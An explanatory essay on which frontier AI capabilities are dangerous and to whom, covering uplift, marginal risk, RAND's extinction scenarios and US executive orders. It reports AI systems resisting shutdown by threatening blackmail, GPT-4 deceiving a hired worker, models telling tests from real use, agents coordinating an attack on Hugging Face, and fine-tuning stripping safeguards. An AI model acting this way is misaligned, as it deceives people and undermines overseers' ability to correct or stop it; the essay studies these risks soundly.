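# Which frontier AI capabilities would be dangerous, and in whose hands

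## Capability, access and actor: the three parts of a threat

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones at the time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer scientific questions, unlike older systems built for a single job such as playing chess. Which models count as frontier AI changes as the technology improves. The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit, used nearly the same definition and applied it to the early models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

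A capability is what a model can do when a competent user prompts it well, equips it with tools and gets its best performance. Many of the capabilities that worry governments are dual-use, meaning that the same skill can be used to help people or to do serious harm. Suppose the owner of a small web shop pastes the code for her order page into a chatbot and asks whether anything is wrong with it. She learns that any customer can read another customer's order by changing one number in the page's address, and she fixes the page that afternoon. A thief who asked the same question about the same code could get the same answer and use it to collect customers' names, addresses and purchases.

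The model is identical in the two cases. Its skill at finding flaws harms nobody until somebody wants the data, can get an answer out of the model, and can reach the shop's page. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) criticizes AI companies' safety policies for using thresholds that measure capabilities, which are only the source of a risk, and omit the attacker and the path to the damage.

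### Two kinds of access

"Access" covers both what a person may do with a model and what the model can act on.

People can have different degrees of access to a model. The narrowest common form is filtered chat, where people use the model with the developer's safeguards in place. Safeguards are measures that limit misuse, such as training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, checking accounts, and monitoring use. An API (application programming interface) lets customers send requests from their own software, so they can send thousands of requests or build the model into a larger tool. Some developers also sell fine-tuning, further training on the customer's own examples, which can weaken or remove the model's refusals. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) cites an experiment that removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service.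 Under vetted access, a developer releases a model or its riskiest functions only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked, and it may turn off some filters for them.

The widest form of access is possession of the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Whoever has them can run and alter the model without its developer, and an open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. A developer that hosts its model can watch and limit usage, cut off an account, repair a safeguard or withdraw the model, but Toh and Jain point out that it can do none of this with a downloaded copy. They also cite researchers who undid the safety training of a large Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing. The developer can't undo the release either. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which stops casual users, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an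 assessment by more than 100 independent experts, a determined person can still find one elsewhere. Theft of the weights would remove the developer's control in the same way, though the experts knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025.

The developer's own staff can use a model before any of these channels opens, perhaps before all its safeguards exist. They also have access to models that are fully closed to the public.

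American officials separate capability from access in a similar way. In the glossary of NIST, the national standards institute, a model counts as a *dual-use foundation model* even if its provider ships it with safeguards meant to block the dangerous uses.

The second kind of access is a model's access to tools and systems that let it act. By itself, a language model only returns an answer. Programmers can wrap it in software that prompts it for a plan, runs the plan step by step and supplies tools such as a web browser. The UK government paper calls this software a scaffold. The result is an AI agent, which uses tools to pursue a task over many steps without approval of each one. How much an agent can do depends on the accounts, networks and machines it can reach. Toh and Jain grade autonomy from 0 to 4. At level 0, the system only responds to prompts. At level 1, it uses tools within a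 single turn while a person confirms, and at level 2 it carries out longer plans with human checkpoints. At level 3, it works for extended periods with delegated authority over outside actions, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, start further agents or change its own deployment. They would put systems at levels 3 and 4 under stricter control even where capability test results alone would not justify it.

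People's access to a model varies independently of the model's access to other systems. A hobbyist with downloaded weights may connect the model to nothing, while a bank may let a heavily filtered model move money. The British statement that an AI must gain control over weapons or financial systems before it could threaten human survival concerns the model's access to other systems.

### Who directs the harm

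An actor here is whoever directs the harm. Discussions of AI risk often describe actors vaguely. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) read the safety policies of twelve developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", and several policies described no actor at all. Zhang proposes describing attackers by six attributes: skill with AI, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Each attribute has tiers that an outsider could check. For example, money runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and time from less than a day to more than six months.

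All six items are capacities. The list leaves out intent, which most people who could do great damage lack. The table below adds intent in broad terms.

| Actor | Usually has | Usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Time, a computer and, in rare cases, the intent | Knowledge, practised hands, money, equipment |
| Expert | Knowledge, practised hands, often a workplace with restricted equipment | Intent, in nearly every case; helpers |
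| Criminal or terrorist group | Intent, some money, people to share the work | Rare specialists, secure facilities |
| State | Money, specialists, institutions, years | A reason to attack that outweighs retaliation |
| Insider at a developer | Unfiltered or early access, knowledge of the safeguards | Intent; often, expertise in weapons |
| The AI system itself | Broad knowledge, speed, the possibility of many copies | Hands, money and accounts, unless it is given them or obtains them; whether it could have harmful aims of its own is in dispute |

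Real attackers do not always fit one row. Zhang's example is a small cell of home-grown extremists with little money or equipment but plenty of knowledge and patience. The rows matter because AI provides some of the things attackers lack but not others. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the biological side, lone actors mainly gain information and help with troubleshooting, but still have to do the physical work. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn the same information into operations. Insiders get round the identity checks and monitoring that safeguards depend on. States gain least relative to their existing capabilities, but a modest improvement may count for more in absolute terms when combined with specialist staff, private data and automated laboratories.

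### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much using an AI increases an actor's chance of success. Safeguards can reduce uplift without making misuse impossible. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which works through an argument that a hypothetical assistant is safe enough to deploy, treats uplift as a difference in risk and counts the effort of getting past refusals against it. If a novice spends more hours tricking the assistant into answering than the answers save, the assistant has provided no uplift.

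Researchers often measure something narrower. Many biological studies have tested whether people write better plans with an AI, but a plan is far from a finished experiment. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the term "real uplift" for cases in which the AI enables an untrained person to competently perform a complex technical task. A model might improve people's plans without giving them that competence, so a claim of "uplift" should specify what the AI helps people do.

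Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools, including models already released, make possible. A new model may help a novice far more than a library would and still add almost no risk if an equally helpful model is already free to download. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) made the idea prominent in the debate over open weights and proposed a six-step analysis. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) lists the steps: specify the threat, establish the existing risk, establish the existing defences, give evidence of the added risk, judge how hard the added risk is to defend against, and state the assumptions. The method does not weigh benefits, so it cannot by itself settle whether to release a model.

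The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies this idea. Reflection, the developer of Beam, ran a small trial to test whether an unreleased version gave novices more help than Kimi K3, an already released model, in planning the reconstruction of a virus that could serve as a weapon. Because the trial had few participants and one marked outlier, the company concluded only that neither model offers novices material help. Even that conclusion has weak support, since a small trial can easily miss a moderate effect. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most current evaluations do not systematically compare models with existing tools.

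Marginal risk also has a built-in weakness, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases can compound into a large one. If ten releases in a row each multiply an attacker's chance of success by 1.1, every increase looks tolerable, but the chance ends up about 2.6 times as high as it started.

### Expected harm

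These pieces fit into one sum. For each class of actor, over a year:

expected harm = number of actors × chance that one of them makes an attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × damage if it does

Adding up the classes gives the total harm, and subtracting the same total calculated without AI gives the harm that AI adds. Murray, Barrett and colleagues use almost the same formula, but they replace the chance that an actor makes an attempt with the number of attempts per actor, which suits criminals who attack every week. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) merges the first two terms into a number of attacks, then multiplies the AI-enabled harm by a factor for how the model is released. The factor is 1 for a public API, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for open weights.

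AI can increase any of the four terms. It can draw in people who would never have tried, let each person try more often, improve their odds, or lead them to a more harmful weapon. An attack usually needs several steps in a row, so the third term, the chance of success, is the product of the chances at each step. If an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, it succeeds about 3% of the time, and an AI that makes one step certain raises this only to about 6%. An actor who cannot do one of the steps at all has no chance of success, however much AI helps with the other four. For novices, that step is often the physical one.

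Now compare a small uplift to many novices with a large uplift to a few experts. Every figure below is invented.

| Invented figures, per year | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| People who wish to do mass harm | 20,000 | 50 |
| Chance that one of them tries | 1% | 2% |
| Attempts | 200 | 1 |
| Chance of success without AI | 0.5% | 10% |
| Chance of success with AI | 1% | 40% |
| Added successes | 1 | 0.3 |
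| Added deaths if every success kills 100 | 100 | 30 |
| Added deaths if an expert's success kills 10,000 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Added deaths if AI lets a novice's success kill 10,000 as well | 19,900 | 3,000 |

If every successful attack kills 100 people, novices account for more of the added deaths than experts, although the AI helps each novice far less. If an expert's attack kills 10,000 instead, experts account for thirty times as many added deaths as novices. The two groups add equal numbers of deaths when each expert success kills about 333 people. In the last row, the AI makes novices' attacks deadlier as well as more likely to succeed. Novices then succeed twice a year and kill 10,000 people each time, which is 19,900 more deaths than they would have caused anyway and far more than experts add.

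The answer depends on whether people without expertise remain unable to cause the worst damage. People who expect that barrier to hold will worry about vetted users, states and stolen weights, while those who expect AI to remove it will care most about what the public can get from a chatbot or a download. Modelling so far has not settled which view is right. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of cyberattack and found that AI did not consistently favour weak or strong attackers. All four terms contributed to the increase in harm.

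### What the sum leaves out

The formula leaves out defenders, who use the same AI. The shop owner who fixes her page lowers every thief's chance of success, including those who don't use a chatbot, so a capability could in principle reduce total harm even while giving attackers real uplift. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions Big Sleep, a Google agent that looks for unknown software flaws and reportedly foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025. It is unsettled whether defenders will have the advantage overall. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one opening while a defender must cover them all, and cites early polling in which experts leaned towards attackers having the advantage in the short term.

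Attacks may also cluster. This doesn't change the expected total, because averages add up whether or not events are linked, but an average of two successes a year could mean two every year or twenty in one year out of ten. A trick for getting past a popular model's safeguards, or a release of weights, helps many attackers at once and makes the second pattern more likely. Hospitals that cope with two attacks may fail under twenty, which would also raise the damage per attack that the sum treats as fixed. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that their cyber model leaves out correlation between the stages of an attack.

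The hardest problem is that nobody can check most of the inputs. Data on harm that AI has demonstrably caused are scarce, so modellers ask experts. In the cyber study, nine specialists estimated the terms for one scenario, and they disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities. Language models prompted to play the experts often gave lower figures for those quantities. Murray and colleagues publish their numbers so that experts can see exactly where they disagree, and advise against using the numbers for decisions yet. Anterola and colleagues describe their cyber parameters as illustrative and judge the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical threshold.

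## What an AI would need to threaten human survival

*Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* states that an AI would have to control weapons or financial systems before it could threaten human survival. The UK Government Office for Science wrote the paper in October 2023 after consulting more than 50 experts, and marked it as not a statement of government policy. The paper found too little evidence to rule out that future frontier AI could pose an existential threat, meaning one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, but reported that many experts thought this very unlikely.

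They set three conditions. People must give a model some control over systems with large effects, such as weapons or finance, or the model must gain that control itself. It must also be able to manipulate those systems, and to defeat countermeasures while it does so.

An AI can meet the first condition by being given control or by gaining it. A bank gives a model control when it lets the model trade with the bank's own money, while a model that breaks into the bank's computers gains control itself. The last condition depends on people as much as on the model. The officials wrote that new capabilities become dangerous only when the strategies for managing them also fail, so a model that could threaten a badly defended world might be only a nuisance in a better defended one. An AI could also cause deaths indirectly, for example by setting off a war between two states.

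The paper describes three pathways to disaster. In the first, misalignment, a highly autonomous and self-improving system pursues its goals in a way that harms human interests, and people can't correct it or switch it off. In the second, fierce competition leaves one company so far ahead that its model controls several key systems, or underlies the other models that control them, and these systems then fail together in ways nobody expected. In the third, overreliance, people gradually hand over critical systems to AI until they depend irreversibly on technology they don't fully understand.

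Only the misalignment pathway requires a model that resists its operators. In the other two, people give the model control themselves, and an ordinary defect might then be enough to threaten human survival. A country whose power grid and hospitals ran on one model would struggle to turn it off even if the model did not resist.

### Five capabilities and their first appearances

The experts named five capabilities that would make such outcomes likelier:

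- agency and autonomy
- the ability to evade shutdown or human oversight, including by copying itself or moving its own code to other machines
- cooperation with other highly capable AIs
- situational awareness, meaning a model's grasp of its own circumstances
- self-improvement

Situational awareness worried them because a model that behaved differently in training and in use could hide harmful traits from its developers.

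In 2023 these five capabilities were mostly predictions. The paper's example of an autonomous agent was AutoGPT, a program that often got stuck in a loop. By autumn 2026 all five had appeared in some form.

Autonomy is the clearest case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) mentions recent agents that acted autonomously and maliciously. Agents also cooperated in these incidents. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, after agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board.

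Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) describes a test in which Anthropic found that its model sometimes threatened to expose a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its task. This blackmail is an attempt to avoid shutdown, but escaping to other machines would be a much bigger step, and Axios still lists self-replication among the things a rogue AI could do in theory. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found signs of situational awareness, with models more often distinguishing tests from real use.

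Evidence on AI self-improvement has changed quickly. In July 2025, the Brookings commentary found no evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician. In September 2026, Anthropic said Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work. Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share, and people supervised the work, so the figure is evidence that a model is helping to build its successors, but not that it can improve itself unaided.

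None of this meets the three British conditions. According to Axios, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. Axios adds that they would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding what they do and gaining access to real-world systems. The report's conclusion predates the incidents of summer 2026. It is also hard to say how far any of the five capabilities has developed, because there were no agreed measures for them in 2023, and a phrase like "in some form" can mean anything from a staged test to a working skill.

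### RAND's attempt to describe an extinction

People who work on AI often state their fears as a probability of doom, and their estimates vary widely. The ones Axios collected include 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist; 10% to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, who called such numbers gut feelings.

Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, went about it differently in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). They set aside how likely an AI was to try to kill everyone and asked whether it could succeed. Vermeer gives his own account of the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

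Their hypothesis was that no scenario can be described in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity. They reasoned that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. A single convincing scenario would have disproved the hypothesis. Extinction meant the death of every human being, so the collapse of civilisation alone would not have counted.

The word "conclusively" matters here because a scenario can be plausible and frightening without being conclusive. A team that finds no conclusive scenario hasn't shown that AI is safe. The researchers examined three scenarios.

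**Nuclear weapons.** The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND report at length, lists the three ways RAND's researchers thought AI might lead to nuclear use. A government could deliberately include AI in its nuclear decision-making. An AI could deceive the people who hold launch authority, either with messages that made an adversary look ready to strike or with manipulated technical data. Or it could gain unauthorised control, most likely through computer networks, at a future time when safeguards were weak.

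If one of these worked completely, the AI could launch all of the little over 12,000 nuclear warheads held by nine countries. To kill all of the world's roughly 8.2 billion people, each warhead would have to kill about 680,000 on average, including people in villages, on islands and in mountains far from any target. The team therefore also considered the after-effects. Vermeer writes that even explosions over the most fuel-dense places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and that there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland. He expects that some people would survive and might rebuild the species.

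A disease that infected everyone and killed 99.99% of them would leave about 820,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people alive, or 100 in a city of a million. Vermeer puts the smallest population that could eventually revive the species at a few thousand. A catastrophe would have to kill about 99.99995% of humanity to leave only 4,000 people alive.

The researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality. But the disease would never reach some people, because communities would isolate themselves once they understood what was happening. An AI would have to find these survivors and kill them by other means. The researchers couldn't determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, and they couldn't rule out the possibility.

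**Greenhouse gases.** Some industrial gases warm the planet far more strongly than carbon dioxide and stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred megatons of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would make the whole Earth uninhabitable. Ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would still leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles.

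This scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. In the passages that The Sociable quotes, the researchers call it a true extinction threat and a potential falsification, but add that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in bringing it about. The obstacle is concealing the work, because 300 megatons over 20 years is 15 million tons a year, and somebody would have to build and supply the plants without international monitors noticing.

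Attackers could also combine methods. The RAND researchers note that a pathogen wouldn't need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centres. A small, impoverished population might then die out in the next natural disaster, without another attack.

### Whether all four requirements are necessary

The team concluded from the three scenarios that an AI would need four things. It must aim to cause extinction, control the physical systems that create the threat, be able to persuade or deceive people so that they help it and don't detect it, and keep operating after the people who maintain it are gone. Vermeer says that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. That is a strong claim, and the case for some of the four is weaker than for others.

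The objective is the most disputed. The RAND researchers concluded that none of the extinction scenarios they studied could happen by accident. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that a catastrophe requires no hostility. A system may seek resources, continued operation or greater freedom of action because these help with its task. In the best-known illustration, which the Brookings commentary retells from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a superintelligent system given the task of making paper clips takes resources away from everything else and then fights the people who try to stop it.

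The two positions are closer than they look. RAND argues that a person or an AI would have to go after the last isolated communities, which a malfunction alone wouldn't do. The paper-clip maker might do so to take their land or to keep the survivors from causing trouble. It might also kill them without planning to, as people have wiped out other species by clearing their habitat. Extinction therefore needn't be the goal. It is enough that an AI pursues something incompatible with human survival and keeps pursuing it after most people are dead. The goal could also be a person's, with the AI used to carry it out.

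It would be harder for an AI to do without control over physical systems, since warheads and chemicals have to be moved, but it can exercise that control through people. One of RAND's nuclear routes requires no access to launch systems, only giving false information to a leader who has that access. When researchers asked GPT-4 to hire a human to get past a test designed to keep out bots, it did so by pretending to be a person with impaired vision, according to the Brookings commentary. Some experts consulted by the UK government's science office expected future models to be good at manipulating users into carrying out physical tasks. Robots may reduce the need for human helpers. In a separate paper on robotics, RAND warns that a software update could turn millions of robots into bodies for AI-enabled adversaries.

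In the pathogen scenario, an AI would seem to need the ability to survive without human maintainers. Data centres need electricity, cooling and spare parts, so an AI that killed its technicians too early would stop working before it reached the last survivors. In the gas scenario, however, once enough gas is in the air, it keeps heating the planet whether or not any computer is running. The Sociable's summary lists RAND's minimum requirements for that scenario as large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the objective, and does not mention surviving without people. If that summary is right, the gas scenario needs fewer than the four things Vermeer calls indispensable. An AI could also wait, and move against people only when machines could replace them.

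An AI would need to persuade or deceive people only while they could still intervene. It would not need to deceive a government that had already handed over its critical systems, and a dictator's AI could rely on his orders instead. The handover may also be hard to recognize. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) gives the example of systems that score credit or moderate speech, where a person formally has the final say but the system has already shaped the choice.

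Three requirements remain after these tests, fewer than on RAND's list: a physical means that eventually reaches everyone, something that keeps the process going until the end, and a failure by people to stop it. These are close to the three British conditions. RAND's four hurdles are also not independent. A model that became much better at planning might also become better at deception and at running machines, so one advance could clear several hurdles at once.

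### Losing control first

Some existential risk researchers replied that RAND had examined the wrong moment, because the decisive step is the loss of control, which is much easier to bring about than the deaths of 8.2 billion people who are still free to defend themselves. Conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They use enough force to end resistance. In May 1940, the Dutch army capitulated the day after German bombers killed around 1,000 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population. An AI that took power in this way could bring about extinction later, by any method and over any length of time. It could set one part of the population against another, as human rulers have done.

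The argument weakens two of RAND's requirements. An AI needs secrecy only while people can act on what they discover, and an AI that already rules and is in no hurry has time to build machines that maintain themselves. It could also spend centuries hunting for isolated communities, so their isolation would be less of an obstacle.

The example of Rotterdam is weaker evidence than it seems. When Germany bombed the city, its army had already been fighting in the Netherlands for four days and could occupy the country. An AI would need people or robots to do that, so the requirements of physical control and persuasion would still apply. The occupation also ended after five years, whereas Sienicki and Sienicki count human disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. They insist that each step from an initial failure to a permanent outcome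 needs its own argument.

The same critics object that the RAND team judged what a far more intelligent AI could do by looking at three methods the team had chosen. They have a point, because a list drawn up by people can't include methods nobody has thought of. But the objection also can't be tested. If every failure to find a workable method is blamed only on a lack of human imagination, no study could lower anyone's estimate of the risk. Whatever method it used, an AI would still have to act on Earth, with factories, energy and transport that people could in principle monitor.

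RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends that governments and developers strengthen safety cultures and adopt secure-by-design principles. That advice makes sense even if extinction is implausible.

### Whether extinction is too high a bar

RAND's threshold is extinction, which would exclude a pandemic that left 820,000 people alive or a nuclear war that killed most of humanity. Judging which capabilities threaten human welfare requires a lower threshold, of which there are several.

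Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, distinguishes catastrophic risks from existential ones. A catastrophic risk involves widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the social and political order. An existential risk threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The two levels are far apart, since five million deaths would be about 0.06% of the people now alive. Sienicki and Sienicki divide existential risk into three outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can't recover, and permanent disempowerment. Under permanent disempowerment, people could go on living in comfort but would have no say in where their civilisation was heading.

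Which actors are dangerous depends on whether the threshold is extinction or millions of deaths. To kill five million people, an attacker doesn't have to reach isolated villages, keep data centres running afterwards or want everyone dead. Two of RAND's four requirements, the objective of extinction and the ability to survive without human maintainers, therefore don't apply. The AI doesn't need to be autonomous either, because a state or a terrorist group could supply the intent and carry out the attack, using the model for knowledge it lacked. Most of the dangerous actors at this lower threshold are human, while the concern at the extinction threshold is an AI more capable than any in existence.

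There are still reasons to study extinction separately. It is the one disaster that allows no recovery, and it prevents all later generations from existing. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the academic literature, calls it seemingly unlikely but impossible to rule out. In 2023, hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It is fair to ask how AI could cause extinction, but a mistake to treat the answer as a general verdict on AI. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* makes a related objection, that comparing AI to nuclear attack encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that drove some of the worst dynamics of the nuclear arms race.

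Vermeer opposes shutting AI development down, because people care a great deal about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. But he favours fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics, and research on AI safety. He thinks these measures would also reduce smaller, more certain harms. The first three would help against an AI, a person or a government, by limiting the means of destruction available to any of them.

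### Capability and power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet, which they call normal despite their transformative effects. Their argument about danger distinguishes capability, a system's ability to solve problems, from power, its ability to change the world around it. They argue that humans owe their power to tools rather than to raw intelligence, so greater intelligence in a machine doesn't automatically bring greater power.

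One of Narayanan and Kapoor's diagrams shows two chains leading from rising capability to loss of control. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, a commentary on their essay, identifies the step from capability to power as the main point of disagreement. People who fear superintelligence treat that step as more or less inevitable, so they focus on making the system's goals safe. Narayanan and Kapoor think institutions can block it. Their companion essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, describes a long causal chain between better models and effects on society, with the benefits and risks arising when somebody deploys the models.

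Their proposed controls include auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers that halt a process automatically, and least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its job requires. For example, a company might let a model draft payments but not send them, while a person approves each one and the bank blocks any unusual total. If the company switched to a much more capable model, the new model still couldn't send the money. In 2023, the UK government's science office similarly listed careful choice of the tools a model can access among possible safety measures.

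One serious difficulty is that people may give AI this power voluntarily. Letting an AI send transfers without approval is faster, and a company whose competitors have stopped checking may stop too. *Existential and/or Normal Technology* expects the profit motive and the rivalry between the United States and China to push AI past the obstacles to its deployment. That could end in the dependence described in the British overreliance pathway. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that this is a reason for better rules, since law and insurance can influence people's choices, but their answer assumes that the rules will be in place before people become dependent.

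The other difficulty is that some capabilities are themselves ways of getting power. A model that finds flaws in software may find one in the company's approval system, and a persuasive model may talk the accountant into approving a transfer. The British phrase "given or gain" covers both the power people grant a model and the power it gets for itself, but least privilege deals well only with the first. How much this matters depends on whether the barriers improve as fast as the models. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with earlier technologies or easy to control.

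Somebody also has to enforce least privilege. A company can restrict its own agents, but nobody sets the permissions for a copy that a stranger runs on his own machine. The limits then have to be built into the systems the copy might attack or use, such as a bank's approvals, a laboratory supplier's checks on its customers, and the procedures for launching a missile. Narayanan and Kapoor would put much of the effort there anyway, because they prefer resilience to attempts to stop the technology from spreading. They think such attempts concentrate power and create single points of failure, which are the second of the three British pathways.

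## The American legal definition of a dangerous model, 2023 to 2026

A government has to define which models are dangerous before it can inspect them or keep them from some people. The United States has tried to do this twice since 2023, both times by executive order, a president's written instruction to federal agencies that a later president can cancel. The first order contained a public definition with three example dangers, while the second relies on a classified test for one danger.

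### The definition of October 2023

The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which President Biden signed as Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, defined a "dual-use foundation model" first by size and generality. The model had to have at least tens of billions of parameters, be trained on broad data, generally by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the training material from other parts), and be useful in a wide range of contexts. These clauses excluded small models and models that only designed proteins, however dangerous they were.

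The model also had to perform at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety, or be easy to modify so that it did. The order gave three examples:

- substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws in a wide range of targets
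- permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation

Only the first example specifies an actor, the novice. A model that let trained virologists build a far deadlier weapon but was useless to novices would not match that example, though it might still have counted because "such as" makes the list open-ended. The cyber example describes the method and the targets but not the attacker, who could be a teenager, a ransomware gang or a state. The third example doesn't specify who evades control. It most naturally means the model, but a person who used a model to hide something from inspectors would also fit the words. None of the three mentions which tools, accounts or machines the model can reach.

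The order's reporting rules used the term "non-state actors" instead of "non-experts". At least until the government issued its own testing guidance, companies had to report their tests of whether models could help such actors with biological weapons (Federal Register, 2023). The term covers a terrorist cell with two microbiologists, who would not count as "non-experts".

A model met the definition even if its developer shipped it with safeguards. The order gives no reason for this, but one follows from its wording about easy modification. Training a model to refuse leaves the skill in the weights, and others can easily undo that training. The drawback is that the definition treated closely guarded and unguarded models alike. It was useful for identifying models that deserved attention, but not for distinguishing acceptable releases from reckless ones.

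### Why the order counted operations

Because nobody knows for certain what a model can do until somebody has built and tested it, the order based its reporting duty on a cruder test, the amount of computing used in training. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. They had to disclose planned training runs, who held the weights and how they protected them, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Commerce Department could replace this provisional threshold with other technical conditions.

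The order also required reports on computing clusters with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, a cluster of that size would need about eleven and a half days to perform 10^26 operations. Clusters run well below full speed during training, so a month is more realistic.

A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations used to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in its training data, and then by six. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so it took roughly 3.8 × 10^25 operations, less than half the American threshold. No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed the order.

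Compute has advantages as a stand-in for capability. A developer can calculate it before training starts, and an inspector can compare the figure with purchases of chips and electricity. Compute is expensive, so a threshold this high does not affect universities and small companies. Among models of the same generation, those trained with more compute have also tended to be more capable across tasks.

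The first argument against the compute threshold is that training becomes more efficient. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a model that required 10^26 operations in 2023 would need an eighth of that in 2026 and would escape the rule. DeepSeek's V3, a Chinese model that came close to the leading American ones at the end of 2024, used about 3.3 × 10^24 operations by the same rule of thumb (it activates only 37 billion parameters for each token), or a thirtieth of the threshold. Developers can also improve a model without a bigger training run, by letting it reason for longer before it answers or by training a small model on a large one's output.

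Compute is also a measure of general ability rather than danger. The order partly allowed for this by setting a limit a thousand times lower, 10^23 operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A fixed limit also misses some dangerous models, and as chips get cheaper it catches more ordinary ones that add little to what people can already download.

These are strong objections to using compute to define danger, but weaker objections to using it to decide which companies must answer questions, as the 2023 order did. A false alarm creates some paperwork for a company. Missing a dangerous model is worse, and misses become more common each year unless someone lowers the compute threshold.

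### Repeal, and testing by agreement

President Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). That ended the reporting duty. The definition remains in NIST's glossary, but it imposes no obligations.

Testing continued under agreements between developers and the government. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed theirs in August 2024 with the AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and other large developers signed later. By May 2026 CAISI had evaluated models before deployment more than 40 times, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests*. The public has seen little of this work. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) asked the White House about reports that CAISI had been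 ordered to stop publishing its findings.

### Covered frontier models

The second attempt followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 of Mythos, a model alarmingly good at finding software flaws. On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order introduces the term "covered frontier model" without defining it. It gives officials 60 days to develop classified tests of "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a score above which a model is covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models qualify after consulting the White House and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. The order sets no minimum size or compute and doesn't specify which attackers are of concern.

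A developer can then choose whether to cooperate. It may ask whether a model qualifies, help select "trusted partners" who get the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. Public release may come later still. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute points out in Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) that a company can decline the programme but not the designation, which rests on a benchmark it can't see or contest. The order attaches no penalty to the designation, so a lot depends on what else the government can do to a company that declines the programme.

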